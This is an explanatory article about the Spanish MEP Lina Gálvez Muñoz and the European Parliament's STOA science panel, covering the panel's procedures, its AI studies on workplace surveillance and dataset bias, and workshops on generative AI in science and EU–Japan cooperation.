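# Lina Gálvez Muñoz and the European Parliament's STOA panel on artificial intelligence

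## How the STOA panel works and what Gálvez does in it

Lina Gálvez Muñoz is a Spanish economic historian and a member of the European Parliament (MEP) in the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) group. Since 2019 she has served on the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, a group of MEPs who commission and oversee scientific advice for the Parliament. The Panel is still known as STOA, short for Science and Technology Options Assessment, its name until October 2018. Its members elected her First Vice-Chair in October 2024. In that post she has led discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) in science and announced a study on generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content.

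In October 1985 the Parliament adopted a report by the MEP Rolf Linkohr, who wanted an autonomous office to assess technology for the committees and political groups. STOA began as an 18-month pilot in March 1987 and became permanent in September 1988, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment offices.

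### Members and Bureau

The Panel has grown with nearly every term. It had 15 members from six committees until 2015, then 24 from eight. STOA's *History and mission* lists 27 members from eleven committees, as does the October 2024 announcement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. Civic Tech Field Guide's June 2026 directory entry, *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)*, lists 28 from twelve and links to the Parliament's own page, so the Panel has probably gained a seat since the election.

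The European Parliament's *STOA-reglement* (2019), the Dutch text of the STOA Rules with the amendments of 2020, sets out how the panel's 27 seats are divided. The committee on industry, research and energy appoints six members. The committees on employment, environment, the internal market, transport and agriculture appoint three each, and those on legal affairs, culture, civil liberties, regional development and international trade appoint one each. The last seat goes to the Vice-President of the Parliament responsible for STOA. Gálvez is a full member of the industry committee, which most likely appointed her. The women's rights committee, which she has chaired in the present term, does not appoint any members.

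Members serve for two and a half years and can serve again. They meet at least six times a year, and the meetings are public and webstreamed. Any MEP may take part, but only Panel members can vote.

The Chair, two Vice-Chairs and the Parliament's Vice-President responsible for STOA prepare those meetings. Together they form the STOA Bureau, which is separate from the Parliament's Bureau, the much more powerful body that adopts the STOA Rules. Filote and Furman (2024) reported in *Linking tech, science & policy*, written for the Parliament's research service, that the Panel re-elected Christian Ehler, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), as Chair on 24 October 2024. Gálvez became First Vice-Chair and Ivars Ijabs, a Latvian liberal, became Second Vice-Chair. The responsible Vice-President is Victor Negrescu, a Romanian member of Gálvez's own group.

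Ehler has led STOA since March 2022, so Gálvez's "leadership" can only mean her share in a Bureau of four and the events she led. A Vice-Chair sometimes stands in for the Chair at a Panel meeting, as Ijabs did on 29 February 2024, according to the minutes (STOA, 2024).

Gálvez is almost certainly still Vice-Chair in December 2026. *European Parliament’s Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024) gives the new Bureau's term as two and a half years, which takes it to April 2027. It was published by the European Science-Media Hub, STOA's outlet for journalists and the public. The last mid-term change came slightly sooner than that, in March 2022, after an election in October 2019. Even on that timing, her term would run past December 2026 unless she left early.

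### From proposal to publication

Any MEP or body of the Parliament may propose a project. The STOA Bureau usually adds a recommendation, according to EPTA's 2017 description of the process. The Panel can then accept, modify, merge or reject the proposal. Members consider how relevant the subject is to the Parliament's work, whether it is properly scientific or technological, how well it fits the Panel's priorities, and what scientific information on it is available. They can consult outside experts before deciding. If the Panel approves a study against the vote of the responsible Vice-President, the study also needs the consent of the Parliament's Bureau.

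The decision itself can be quick. At the meeting of 18 January 2024, according to the minutes from STOA (2024), the Italian S&D member Patrizia Toia proposed a foresight study on the EU's next research programme, and the Panel discussed and approved it under one agenda item among several. (A foresight study works out several plausible futures, so that politicians can prepare choices, without predicting which one will happen.)

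Outside contractors then do most of the work. The Parliament's officials normally hold an open tender and sign a framework contract with a contractor, who must be able to draw on scientific institutes in several member states. The contractor supplies the scientific analysis, scenarios and policy options, and must present the results in a form lay readers can follow. Up to 15% of the price may go on publicity. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the Parliament's in-house research staff, provides STOA's secretariat through its Scientific Foresight Unit and manages the budget.

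During the work, the contractor keeps the Panel informed of interim results. The finished study normally goes to a Panel meeting, where its authors present it and members ask questions, and STOA publishes it online. In April 2025 Gálvez announced a study of generative AI and open science, the practice of making publications, data, code and methods available for others to check and reuse. Its outside author was due to appear before the Panel on 9 July 2026. The European Science-Media Hub published its press material on the study, *Shaping the future of open science in Europe* (2026), the day before, so such material can reach the public before the Panel discusses a study.

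The Panel decides on every STOA activity and therefore carries political responsibility for STOA's work. Members approve the Panel's annual report, but under the Rules they do not approve or vote on the results of studies. Those findings are the authors' own and need not reflect the view of the Parliament's majority. Studies are also not binding, so a committee can build a policy option into a draft law or leave the study unread. The minutes from STOA (2014) record that Paul Rübig, the Chair elected that year, reminded new members at their first meeting that STOA was an advisory body.

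This hands-off rule has one exception. The Panel may send a study to independent outside scientists for review, delay publication until the review is finished, and decide not to publish if the review is negative.

In autumn 2023 members disagreed about how much further they could go, a dispute described in Science|Business' *EU Parliament science panel to update rules after pharma report controversy* (2023). STOA published an outside report on pharmaceutical innovation and access to medicines on 27 October and took it offline three days later. Ehler and another EPP member, Pernille Weiss, had sent the authors questions, mostly about their method and the evidence for their recommendations. Weiss was also steering part of the EU's pharmaceutical reform through the Parliament, and her draft was closer to the industry's position than the report was. The secretariat blamed a "clerical error",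 saying staff had released the text before the authors had dealt with the questions. STOA published the final version on 23 November with a question-and-answer section added.

Nobody had asked for a formal review, and several members argued that without one there were no grounds for delay. Maria Manuel Leitão Marques, of Gálvez's group, said it would be "a dangerous loophole" if any member could hold up a study whose conclusions they disliked. Ehler said some members thought they should raise political questions and leave the academic process alone, while others wanted to be able to ask questions that would improve the study. The dispute doesn't prove that politics delayed the report, but it suggests that the Rules don't settle the independence of STOA's authors, which the Panel has to maintain and has argued about.

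On 18 January 2024 the Panel endorsed new guidelines for conducting and publishing studies, after discussing open questions about the draft. The wording of the minutes is unclear, but Gálvez probably raised those questions. The minutes don't record what she asked or whether the text changed as a result. At the same meeting she asked Stephen Quest, then head of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, how the Centre and STOA could cooperate and share information better. Quest replied that information had to be easy to access, for instance through newsletters.

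### AI among the Panel's priorities

STOA was already studying AI before Gálvez joined. Kuljanic and Millar (2019), reviewing the 2014–2019 term for the Parliament's research service, listed AI and algorithms among the subjects of its studies. On 13 February 2020, with Gálvez now a member, the Panel put "artificial intelligence and other disruptive technologies" first among its three themes, ahead of the Green Deal and quality of life. In November 2022 it decided to focus more on the same three areas, renaming the first "Digitalisation & AI", and encouraged members to fit their proposals to them. The programme still covers many subjects besides AI. STOA published 13 studies and one briefing in 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *STOA publishes annual report for 2024* (2025), and the topics included textiles, alternative proteins and fishing technologies.

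It is hard to establish how much any of this has influenced law. Filote and Furman credit the Panel with a "crucial role" in shaping the EU's AI rules, particularly the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. They wrote this on the blog of the service that runs STOA and trace no article or amendment to a study, so the claim is best read as an institution's description of itself. The older EPTA entry acknowledges that laws seldom cite studies, that policymakers draw on many sources at once, and that an objective way of measuring STOA's effect on decisions was still a goal. Its indirect evidence is also thin, and comes partly from Panel members, who are unlikely to be neutral judges of their own panel. In a 2014 survey, the 15 members of the time and a sample of staff rated STOA a credible source but saw room to improve its information and its reach among other MEPs.

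### Gálvez's route to the Panel

Before joining the STOA panel, Gálvez worked in universities and regional government. According to the CV on her website, she received her doctorate from the European University Institute in Florence in 1998, taught at Reading, Seville and Carlos III in Madrid, and then moved to Pablo de Olavide University in Seville, where she was a vice-rector from 2007 to 2012. Most of her listed publications are about gender, work and care, and one from 2018 is about robots and employment. She was Andalusia's minister for knowledge, research and universities in 2018–2019 and entered the European Parliament in 2019.

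She was an ordinary member of the Panel in her first term. The Bureau elected in October 2019 had Eva Kaili as Chair, Ehler and Ijabs as Vice-Chairs, and Ewa Kopacz as the responsible Vice-President. From 2022 Ehler was Chair, with Ivo Hristov and Ijabs as Vice-Chairs. STOA therefore produced its AI studies of 2019–2024 before she held any office on the Panel.

Her website also says that in 2019 she was "la primera parlamentaria española" elected to STOA. The Spanish phrase is feminine and can mean either the first Spanish member or the first Spanish woman. She was not the first Spanish member, because Juan Carlos Girauta Vidal, a Spanish MEP, sent his apologies for the Panel's constituent meeting in October 2014, which he would have had little reason to do unless he belonged to it. She may have been the first Spanish woman, but confirming that would require the membership lists back to 1987.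 Susana Solís Pérez is on the list in Internet-in-a-Box's *Science and Technology Options Assessment*, a 2023 copy of an encyclopedia article, but that list is later than 2019 and so doesn't contradict the claim. The word "elected" is loose, since committees appoint the Panel's members.

### What counts as hers

Gálvez's remarks at meetings and events are evidence of her views, though the available version is often a summary by Parliament staff, which can support the gist of a remark but not its exact wording. She chaired events and announced studies as an office-holder, which does not make the speakers' or researchers' conclusions hers. The Panel's decisions during her membership were collective, and they are evidence of her own position only if a document names her as the proposer or records her vote.

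The programme for the event on AI in science on 29 April 2025, for example, lists Gálvez for the welcome and introductory remarks (STOA, 2025). According to a staff account from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), she closed the event by calling for science to take full benefit of AI without disturbing scientific dialogue, and then announced the study on generative AI. The call is her opinion, as paraphrased by a staff member. She could announce the study as Vice-Chair, but the decision to commission it belonged to the Panel, and the study's findings are those of the researchers who wrote it.

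## Desk studies on AI during Gálvez's first term on the panel

The Panel decided to set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) on 19 December 2019, eight weeks before it put AI first among its themes. Eva Kaili, then the Chair, announced the Centre on 29 January 2020 at a workshop with Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy. Three weeks later the Commission published its White Paper on AI, the policy paper that preceded the AI Act.

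In *Artificial intelligence made in Europe* (2020), the STOA official Kritikos wrote that Kaili expected the Centre (C4AI) to coordinate work on AI, provide expertise and set global standards. STOA's *AI Repository* (2021) described a more modest job of producing studies, holding public events and exchanging information. In practice the Centre looks more like a label than a separate institute, because STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022) credits it with events and publications that the report lists elsewhere as ordinary STOA projects. The Centre also ran a web page with a glossary and a list of AI legislation, and helped MEPs keep track of the AI Act.

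C4AI made podcasts with the OECD, and Gálvez contributed to two of them. The 2021 episode was about innovation, regulation and the role of citizens. In the 2022 episode, on AI in healthcare, she spoke about the Parliament's work and the importance of legislating on AI, according to *STOA releases its second series of podcasts on artificial intelligence* (Lekaviciute, 2022).

### Boucher's 2020 guide to AI

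Kuljanic and Lipp (2020), in *Artificial intelligence is revolutionising our future*, counted more than 20 STOA publications on AI in two years. The broadest is *Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020), an accessible guide for MEPs to how AI works, why it matters and what they could do about it. Philip Boucher, who worked in STOA's secretariat, wrote it in-house as a desk study, using existing literature and law without new experiments or data.

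Boucher sorted AI techniques into three "waves". In the first, symbolic AI, human experts write precise rules that a computer follows step by step. This works best where conditions change little and everything relevant can be measured, and Boucher pointed out that people still use it successfully. The second wave, machine learning, which needs no hand-written rules, drove the boom of the previous two decades. An algorithm gradually adjusts a network of artificial neurons until its outputs are useful. The third wave was speculative and consisted mainly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Boucher defined as AI that shows intelligence in a wide range of contexts and not only in specific niches.

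He similarly distinguished the effects AI was already having from those it might have in future. The present problems included biased outputs, decisions that nobody could explain, markets dominated by a few companies, and military uses. He described the task as a balance between using AI too little, and so missing its benefits, and using it where it works badly. He counted mass job losses, AI that escapes human control, and artificial consciousness among the speculative effects. He thought such scenarios could feed hype but also gave people a chance to consider what they wanted from the technology.

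More than 100 possible measures follow, in three groups of seven themes each:

- **Regulatory and economic:** for example, rules on liability, more competition, and a fairer distribution of benefits and risks.
- **Technological:** for example, better access to good data, and more care in choosing what to use AI for.
- **Societal:** for example, education, ethics frameworks, and a more diverse workforce in AI.

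The list is so long that an MEP could find almost any plausible policy in it, which makes it useful as a set of options but hard to test as advice.

### The guide compared with the AI Act and AI in 2026

Boucher's account of what AI could do has aged worst. He wrote that existing AI was intelligent only in niches "such as playing chess or recognising cats", and that AGI was impossible with the technology of the time and would need a paradigm shift. In 2026 a single model can write software, translate documents and work on research mathematics. By Boucher's definition, the leading models are at least close to AGI. They came from much larger versions of the neural networks in his machine-learning wave, not from the routes he mentioned, which were advanced evolutionary methods, quantum computing and brain emulation. His glossary includes generative adversarial networks, an earlier way of producing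 realistic content, but not language models.

Boucher's point about risk has lasted better. He argued that "AI" covers so many things that it is high-risk, low-risk and everything in between, depending on the application. The AI Act similarly bases its rules on how AI is used, banning some practices, regulating high-risk systems and placing lighter transparency duties on others. But general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fit badly into this scheme because people can adapt them to purposes their developers never planned. Legislators therefore added obligations for the models themselves, with stricter ones for the most powerful, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *How has Parliament responded to the rise of artificial intelligence?* (2024) explains.

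Boucher also listed three institutional choices, which his summary left open: whether to write rules specifically for AI or update general ones, whether to create new bodies, and whether to act at national, EU or global level. With the AI Act, the EU chose AI-specific rules at EU level and a new AI Office inside the Commission. Boucher had the right questions, though the Commission was already consulting on them by June 2020.

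His warning that AI might fall short of its promises is harder to assess. He wrote in 2020 that citizens could see the effects on jobs and privacy, while the promised gains in health, wealth and the environment remained intangible. AI is now an everyday tool for many people, which weakens his claim that the gains are intangible, but widespread use doesn't show that the larger social gains have arrived.

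### The study Gálvez proposed

Gálvez's clearest contribution to STOA's AI studies was proposing one on surveillance at work. Phoebe Moore of the University of Leicester wrote *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work* for the Panel after Gálvez's proposal, according to *Workplace monitoring in the era of artificial intelligence* (Kritikos, 2020). The subject suited Gálvez's research on work, and she sat on the Panel for the employment committee in the first half of the term. She may also have overseen the project, since at least one Panel member oversees every STOA project, but Kritikos mentions only the proposal.

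Moore asked how employers were introducing technology to track workers, how it affected them, and what protected their rights. The tools included keystroke-recording software, GPS tracking, biometric sensors and microchip implants. She analysed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), compiled country case studies and went beyond desk research by interviewing workers. The interviews can show what monitoring is like in particular jobs, but not how common it is or how often it does harm.

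Moore found that stress and anxiety were rising among monitored employees and that workers' representatives had played only a marginal part in the debate. Kritikos praised the study's "methodological rigour", but he was the STOA administrator responsible for it, so his praise is not an independent assessment.

The legal difficulty is consent. Employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, and the GDPR is written with individuals in mind, while employers collect data on whole groups. The four-page summary of policy options, STOA's *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work* (2020), therefore shifts the decision from the individual worker to collective bargaining. It contains four proposals:

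- **Involve unions at every stage.** A trained union officer would work beside the company's data protection officer, with equal authority. Together they would first negotiate whether the tracking was necessary and proportionate, then choose and design the tools, assess their impact and check them regularly.
- **Extend co-determination to all member states.** Under co-determination, workers sit on management boards and help to decide on changes to working conditions. The brief names eight countries without it, among them Italy and Belgium.
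- **Write codes of conduct.** Data protection officers would draw these up with employers' associations.
- **Govern data collectively.** Consent could then be given through a union, and not only by each worker alone.

The brief also treats not adopting a tracking system as a real option. The proposals are ambitious, and the brief doesn't estimate what they would cost employers. Member states would have to do much of the work, because co-determination depends on national labour law.

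### Two studies from 2022

In May 2022, with the AI Act now in draft, STOA published another study on the workplace, *AI and digital tools in workplace management and evaluation*. It covers software that helps employers recruit, appraise and discipline staff or distribute tasks. The study describes how companies used these systems, assesses their likely effects and reviews the relevant EU law.

*STOA study on the use of artificial intelligence in workplace management* (Boucher, 2022) found that many of the tools were untested, and that AI could make work more precarious, extend surveillance and sometimes obstruct trade unions. It argued that much existing law could still work if legislators adapted it and paid for enforcement. Its policy options covered the AI Act, the planned directive on platform work, and existing rules on data protection, discrimination, safety and working time.

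In the same year, de Miguel Beriain, Nicolás Jiménez and colleagues published *Auditing the quality of datasets used in algorithmic decision-making systems*, which reviewed how biased data affects automated decisions and what the law could do about it. They argued that because human societies are biased, rejecting AI for its bias would hide discrimination without preventing it. They expected that AI would probably one day give less biased recommendations than people do, because people can inspect and correct AI systems. A review of literature and law can't confirm that forecast.

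The authors concluded that the law had gaps and needed additional regulatory tools. In the official summary, *STOA study on auditing the quality of datasets*, García Higuera (2022) repeated that conclusion but also wrote that making existing rules cover new problems mattered more than increasing regulation. An MEP who read only the summary could come away with either message. García Higuera also warned that certifying datasets and AI systems could give false reassurance, because the systems go on learning from new data. He thought regular follow-up checks would be necessary.

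STOA's summaries of the two 2022 studies don't mention Gálvez or name a lead member. The AI chapter of the 2021 annual report names a lead member for each of ten projects and workshops. Gálvez led none of them, while Kaili led or co-led four, including a study of automation and the future of work. In February 2021, Gálvez closed a workshop on AI and satellite data, where she called for the green and digital transitions to be inclusive, particularly of women.

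### What desk research can establish

A desk study can explain the law, bring together existing research and set out choices, but it can't measure how widespread a practice is. That evidence came later for AI at work, when the Commission and its Joint Research Centre surveyed more than 70,000 workers across the EU in 2024 and 2025. Nearly a third used AI chatbots at work, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*.

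The results support some of the earlier concerns, but in milder form. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* reports early evidence that working conditions may be getting worse in some cases, but describes this as avoidable and "far from generalised". A later study from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), which combined desk research with interviews, found that most management software assists human managers rather than replacing them, though it often makes work more intense. Moore correctly identified a problem, but her interviews could not show its scale.

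STOA's study of deepfakes took eight months from start to publication, and the one on automation took sixteen. Descriptions of the technology become outdated fastest, as Boucher's did within a few years. The studies of 2021 and 2022 dealt with a draft AI Act that legislators later amended heavily, so their policy options on the Act are now mostly of historical interest. But the questions about consent and bargaining power at work are still current.

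### Did the studies influence the AI Act?

The European Science-Media Hub, which belongs to STOA, says in *STOA's key work on artificial intelligence* that STOA's work fed into the Parliament's discussions in preparation for the AI Act and was "fundamental" in preparing discussions on several other digital laws. The Hub gives no example of a debate, amendment or article that a study changed.

In November 2021 Axel Voss, a German EPP member, drafted a report for the European Parliament's special committee on AI. His *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021) lists at least five STOA publications among its sources, including Boucher's study and the one by Moore that Gálvez had proposed.

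Whoever wrote Voss's draft seems to have used Boucher's study closely and taken some of the wording from it as well. Boucher calls AI an umbrella term for technologies with "little more in common than" their apparent intelligence. The draft also calls it an umbrella term, for technologies that often have "little more in common than" human-defined objectives and some autonomy. It repeats his waves of AI, his warning about speculative AI and his example of chess.

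Voss's draft adopts Boucher's explanation of AI but not his caution, and its politics are quite different. Boucher wanted Europe to run its own race and to start from social problems, not from the technology. The draft describes a global race that is a "fight for survival" for the EU, and asks for a public debate more focused on AI's enormous potential.

The committee's text led to a non-binding resolution, separate from the AI Act, which the Commission had already proposed in April 2021. MEPs adopted the resolution in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022). The resolution may have shaped the Parliament's position on the Act. If it did, STOA influenced that position indirectly.

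A study's similarity to the Act is weak evidence that it influenced the Act. Vestager was already arguing for caution over high-risk uses at the STOA workshop in January 2020, before Boucher's study came out, so the study and the Act could have drawn on the same ideas. The annual report marks many projects as "relevant" to the AI Act, but STOA chose that label itself and applied it even to the automation study, which came out three months before the Commission proposed the law.

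An amendment would be better evidence if it closely followed an unusual STOA option, such as Moore's proposal for a union officer with equal authority, and its sponsor credited the study. Testimony from the MEPs and staff who negotiated the Act would also help, especially if they could name something they would have written differently without STOA. On the present evidence, STOA helped some members describe AI, but there is no good reason to credit it with any particular rule in the Act.

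## Expert workshops on AI and science, and what Gálvez said at them

Gálvez became more visible in STOA's work on AI once she was Vice-Chair, because members of the Bureau often open, moderate or close its events. She did so at least five times between April 2025 and June 2026. One event was about generative AI in science and another about cooperation with Japan on AI and quantum technology. The other three were about who does research, which disciplines politicians draw on, and whether people can trust research results.

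### The case for faster uptake

"Generative AI and scientific development" took place on 29 April 2025 and lasted three hours. The programme, in the European Parliament's *Generative AI and scientific development* (2025), lists two keynote speakers and two panels of four. The first panel was titled "AI enabled science for a more competitive Europe" and the second "AI and the scientific dialog", so the programme largely separated the economic case for AI from the worries about it.

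Two EU officials on the first panel made most of the arguments for faster uptake of AI. *Generative AI and scientific development* (García Higuera, 2025), a staff account of the event, summarises their remarks. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the European Commission's research department, described efforts to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, a coming strategy for AI in science, and an initiative to attract researchers to the EU. Francesca Campolongo of the Joint Research Centre said the EU was at the forefront of AI research but turned too little of it into innovation. Ana García Robles, of the Big Data Value Association, also spoke about competitiveness and wanted policy to consider small companies as well as big ones.

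García Higuera wrote, incorrectly, that the €200 billion included €20 million for "gigafactories" and that these were sites for cloud storage. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), published eleven weeks before the workshop, gives the amount as €20 billion and describes gigafactories as computing centres for training the largest AI models. The Commission's later page, *AI Gigafactories*, gives the same amount.

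The Commission hoped to raise the €200 billion together with member states and other investors, and its own first contribution was to come from existing programmes. The computing power Russo was offering scientists was still years away. The formal call for bids opened only in July 2026, and the Commission expects construction of the first gigafactory to start in 2027.

Serge Belongie, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, was the first keynote speaker. In the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2025), an interview from the week before, he said that language models let a molecular biologist with no background in computer science write useful code for drug discovery. He expected small teams with little money to benefit, provided European laboratories got easier access to supercomputers.

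Belongie also thought that completely automated research was "still science fiction". That now seems wrong for mathematics, where AI systems had proved famous open problems by late 2026. Experimental science is harder to automate because it needs laboratories and instruments.

### Concerns about papers and peer review

Sonia Contera, an Oxford physicist who gave the second keynote, traced much of the trouble to the way science measures success. Scientists gain credit for publishing many papers, she said in the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist’s opinion* (2025), and AI lets them produce more, which others must then review. Overworked reviewers put proposals into ChatGPT, and this may disclose unpublished ideas to the company that runs it. Belongie added that careless use of AI discourages the volunteers peer review depends on.

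In their description of the event, the organisers went further, suggesting that researchers who can't keep up with the literature might come to rely on AI summaries, while AI writes and evaluates grant applications. They said different AI applications could eventually exchange text in place of a live scientific debate.

Some of this had already begun. The European Science-Media Hub's background article (2025) cited an estimate that researchers had used language models to write at least 10% of the 2024 abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research. It also described a study by Weixin Liang of Stanford and colleagues, who counted words that chatbots favour, such as "commendable" and "meticulous", in 146,000 peer reviews from before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They concluded that chatbots had substantially modified 17% of review reports. Such word counts can estimate chatbot use across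 many reviews, but they can't show which reviewers used a chatbot or whether those reviewers had read the paper first. Both figures are now old, and AI use has most likely grown since.

Contera's own number is much weaker. She said about 15% of what generative AI produces is wrong, but gave no source, and error rates vary widely with the model and the task. Her broader point, that people have to check the output, doesn't depend on the number.

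The second panel discussed remedies. Lex Bouter, an emeritus professor of research integrity in Amsterdam, wanted more attention to honest and checkable conduct. Anita de Waard of the publisher Elsevier called for universities and companies to work together on trust and reproducibility. Elizabeth Gadd, of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, wanted better ways of evaluating research. Sebastián Ventura Soto, a computer scientist at Córdoba, thought new AI tools could help solve the problems. In the discussion, the Portuguese EPP member Ana Vasconcelos raised the issue of fake publications and asked how reliably anyone could detect AI manipulation.

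The researchers on the study that Gálvez announced that day later analysed the recording. Their *STOA Workshop Summary* attributes concern about declining trust in scientific communication to Bouter, Belongie and Wijnand IJsselsteijn, a psychologist on the first panel. IJsselsteijn and Ventura also feared that AI would make scientific language and argument more uniform.

### What the choice of speakers affects

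Invited experts can explain how a problem arises and what institutions want, but their testimony, like a desk study, can't show how common the problem is. Contera's account of overworked reviewers is plausible, for instance, but establishing that many reviewers use chatbots takes a count like Liang's.

The organisers' choice of speakers also influenced which remedies came up, though that doesn't make the speakers wrong. Five of the ten were academics, two were EU officials, and the others came from an industry association, the publisher Elsevier and a coalition for reforming research assessment. Several recommended what their organisations already exist to do. Gadd's coalition works for better research assessment, and Elsevier has an obvious interest in cooperation between universities and publishers. In 2024 an Elsevier journal had published an article that began with a chatbot's stock reply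 and was later withdrawn.

Everyone on the programme held a senior post. The speakers included no doctoral students or junior researchers, whose careers may depend on the publication counts that Contera criticised, and nobody from a company that builds the leading general-purpose models.

On 15 May 2025, the European Commission consulted a larger group of 76 researchers from 11 countries online, according to its *The European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025). A larger group can raise problems that ten people miss, although 76 participants are still not a representative sample of European scientists.

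Gomez's slides *Towards a European Strategy for AI in science*, from around June 2025, list an "EP STOA event", almost certainly this workshop, among the activities that preceded the strategy. Like the workshop's two panels, the slides pair faster uptake of AI with managing its effects on the scientific process. The Commission adopted the strategy on 8 October 2025, according to its *Una Estrategia Europea para la Inteligencia Artificial en la Ciencia* (2025). The slides are evidence that officials counted the workshop as part of the preparation, but they don't identify anything officials changed because of it.

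### Gálvez's position at the workshop

Gálvez's position fell between those of the two panels. According to García Higuera, she opened by asking for a debate on the advantages and risks of AI in science and ways to counter those risks. At the end she endorsed the uptake of AI that the Commission and the Joint Research Centre were promoting, provided it did not interfere with productive scientific dialogue.

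Much of the wording may not be hers. The organisers' description of the event also refers to the "undeniable advantages" of AI, the risks of its "extensive deployment", and the hope that science will get the "full benefits" of AI. Either Gálvez spoke from a text that staff had prepared, or García Higuera borrowed from the description when he wrote his account. The gist is probably reliable in both cases, but the phrases are poor evidence of how she thinks about AI.

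When she announced the study, Gálvez said that the Commission and the Joint Research Centre were already doing excellent work to promote AI, so STOA would complement them by examining open science and the effects of generative AI on scientific exchange. In other words, the Commission would promote adoption and the Parliament's panel would study the consequences. That is a sensible role for an advisory body, and it is more specific than the general wish for benefits without drawbacks, which hardly anyone at the workshop would have opposed.

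Under the Commission's guidelines, researchers should refrain from using generative AI in peer review, but others hope that AI can spot errors human reviewers miss. García Higuera reported no view from Gálvez on whether reviewers should use it, or on whether the uptake of AI should slow if it damages peer review.

### The EU–Japan conference

Three weeks earlier, on 8 April 2025, STOA held a conference in Brussels on AI and quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of matter at very small scales for tasks such as computing. Its partners were Japan's trade promotion agency and the STS forum, which brings scientists, politicians and business leaders together in Kyoto each year. The STS forum's programme (2025) lists Ehler as chair of the first panel, on policy. Gálvez chaired the second, on practical examples of cooperation, and gave closing remarks. The participants' booklet, the European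 Parliamentary Research Service's *EU-Japan cooperation in the areas of quantum and AI* (2025), lists her in the same two roles.

Guedes Ferreira (2025), a member of the Parliament's staff, wrote in *EU-Japan* that Gálvez named data ownership, AI literacy, and the ethical use of AI and quantum technologies as pressing issues. This one-sentence paraphrase includes no proposals from her on any of them.

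The Basque government's office in Brussels, the Delegación de Euskadi para la Unión Europea, took fuller notes and published them in Spanish as *Conferencia del Parlamento Europeo, celebrada el 8 de abril 2025* (2025). During the first panel, someone asked who owns the data used in AI. The questioner isn't named in the notes, but could have been Gálvez, given her interest in the subject. A Japanese official replied that there was no single answer but that discussion was essential. The Commission's representative had no answer either, and spoke of balancing companies' access to valuable data against the protection of citizens.

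The notes do attribute two questions to her in the panel she chaired. Speakers had called international cooperation essential for quantum technology, so she asked how far a more divided world would affect it. Mikael Johansson, of the Finnish computing centre CSC, called fragmentation a serious obstacle because the technology is still immature and needs more research. He recommended cooperation among like-minded people, organisations and countries. This recommendation suits the EU and Japan, but it does not address how to work with countries on the other side of the divide.

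Her second question was whether cooperation with Japan could improve young people's mobility and develop their talent, and what technical difficulties might arise. Serban Georgescu, who runs Fujitsu's European research company and took his doctorate in Tokyo, wanted governments to invest firmly in exchange programmes such as Vulcanus. He said that people who have lived in both Europe and Japan help build ties inside multinational companies. Erik Stangerup, of the quantum software company QunaSys, replied that academics had been moving between the two regions for years, and that the quantum industry needed workers from many disciplines. Neither answer in the notes addresses the technical difficulties.

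All five speakers on her panel worked in organisations with a stake in quantum or high-performance computing, and the organisers had asked for successful examples. The speakers were therefore almost certain to support more cooperation. Both of her questions were about cooperation and talent, and the discussion that followed was much more about quantum technology than AI.

The Basque notes are useful for the gist of the exchange but contain mistakes. The note-taker wrote that Japan had already joined Horizon, the EU's research programme, but according to the Parliament's booklet, negotiations were still under way. The note-taker also described the EU's AI factories as bigger than its gigafactories, but the gigafactories are bigger.

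### Gender, the humanities and research integrity

On 5 November 2025 Gálvez opened and moderated a workshop on gender equality in research. Women account for 34% of researchers in the EU, according to the European Parliament's *Research and Innovation for the Future* (2025). An Austrian listing of the event, era.gv.at's *Research and Innovation for the Future* (2025), gives 33%, possibly only because the statistics are from different years. The organisers argued that Europe was wasting talent and missing perspectives that could lead to better science. The percentage is evidence of the imbalance, but studies of what mixed teams produce would be needed to establish whether they make better discoveries. Neither the workshop's description nor its programme mentions AI.

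Gálvez also introduced the workshop on the humanities and social sciences on 3 February 2026, which had slightly more to do with AI. The European Parliament's *Humanities and social sciences at the heart of Europe’s future* (2026) lists AI governance as one of four areas that should draw on these disciplines, along with the green transition, healthcare and security. No talk on the programme was specifically about AI.

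The European Science-Media Hub's *Beyond technology* (2026) reported the Commission's finding that social science or the humanities were essential to 40% of the topics in the largest part of the EU's research programme. Those topics had €7.2 billion, or 41% of that part's budget, compared with 33% in the previous programme. Gabi Lombardo, who moderated the workshop and directs an alliance representing these disciplines, thought the Commission greatly overestimated their role. Her alliance had looked at the articles from the projects and found that social scientists usually contributed only small parts.

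Lombardo stands to benefit from more money for these fields, but her objection is good. The €7.2 billion is the entire budget of the topics, and a project can meet the requirement while most of its money goes to engineers. This matters for AI policy because a sociologist who joins a project late may be able to study how people react to a system but not help decide what it is for.

Péter Benczúr of the Joint Research Centre described another attempt to widen the evidence, a list of 50 wellbeing indicators to use alongside economic output. He acknowledged that politicians would prefer a single number, like GDP. A list keeps a rise in income from hiding a decline in health, but someone still has to decide which indicators matter most when some improve and others worsen.

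AI was a more substantial subject at the research integrity workshop on 10 June 2026. The two-hour event also covered publication pressure, social media and threats to academic freedom, and included one ten-minute talk on AI, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The future of European research*. Julia Prieß-Buchheit of Kiel University gave that talk. She also coordinated the study Gálvez had announced, according to the European Science-Media Hub.

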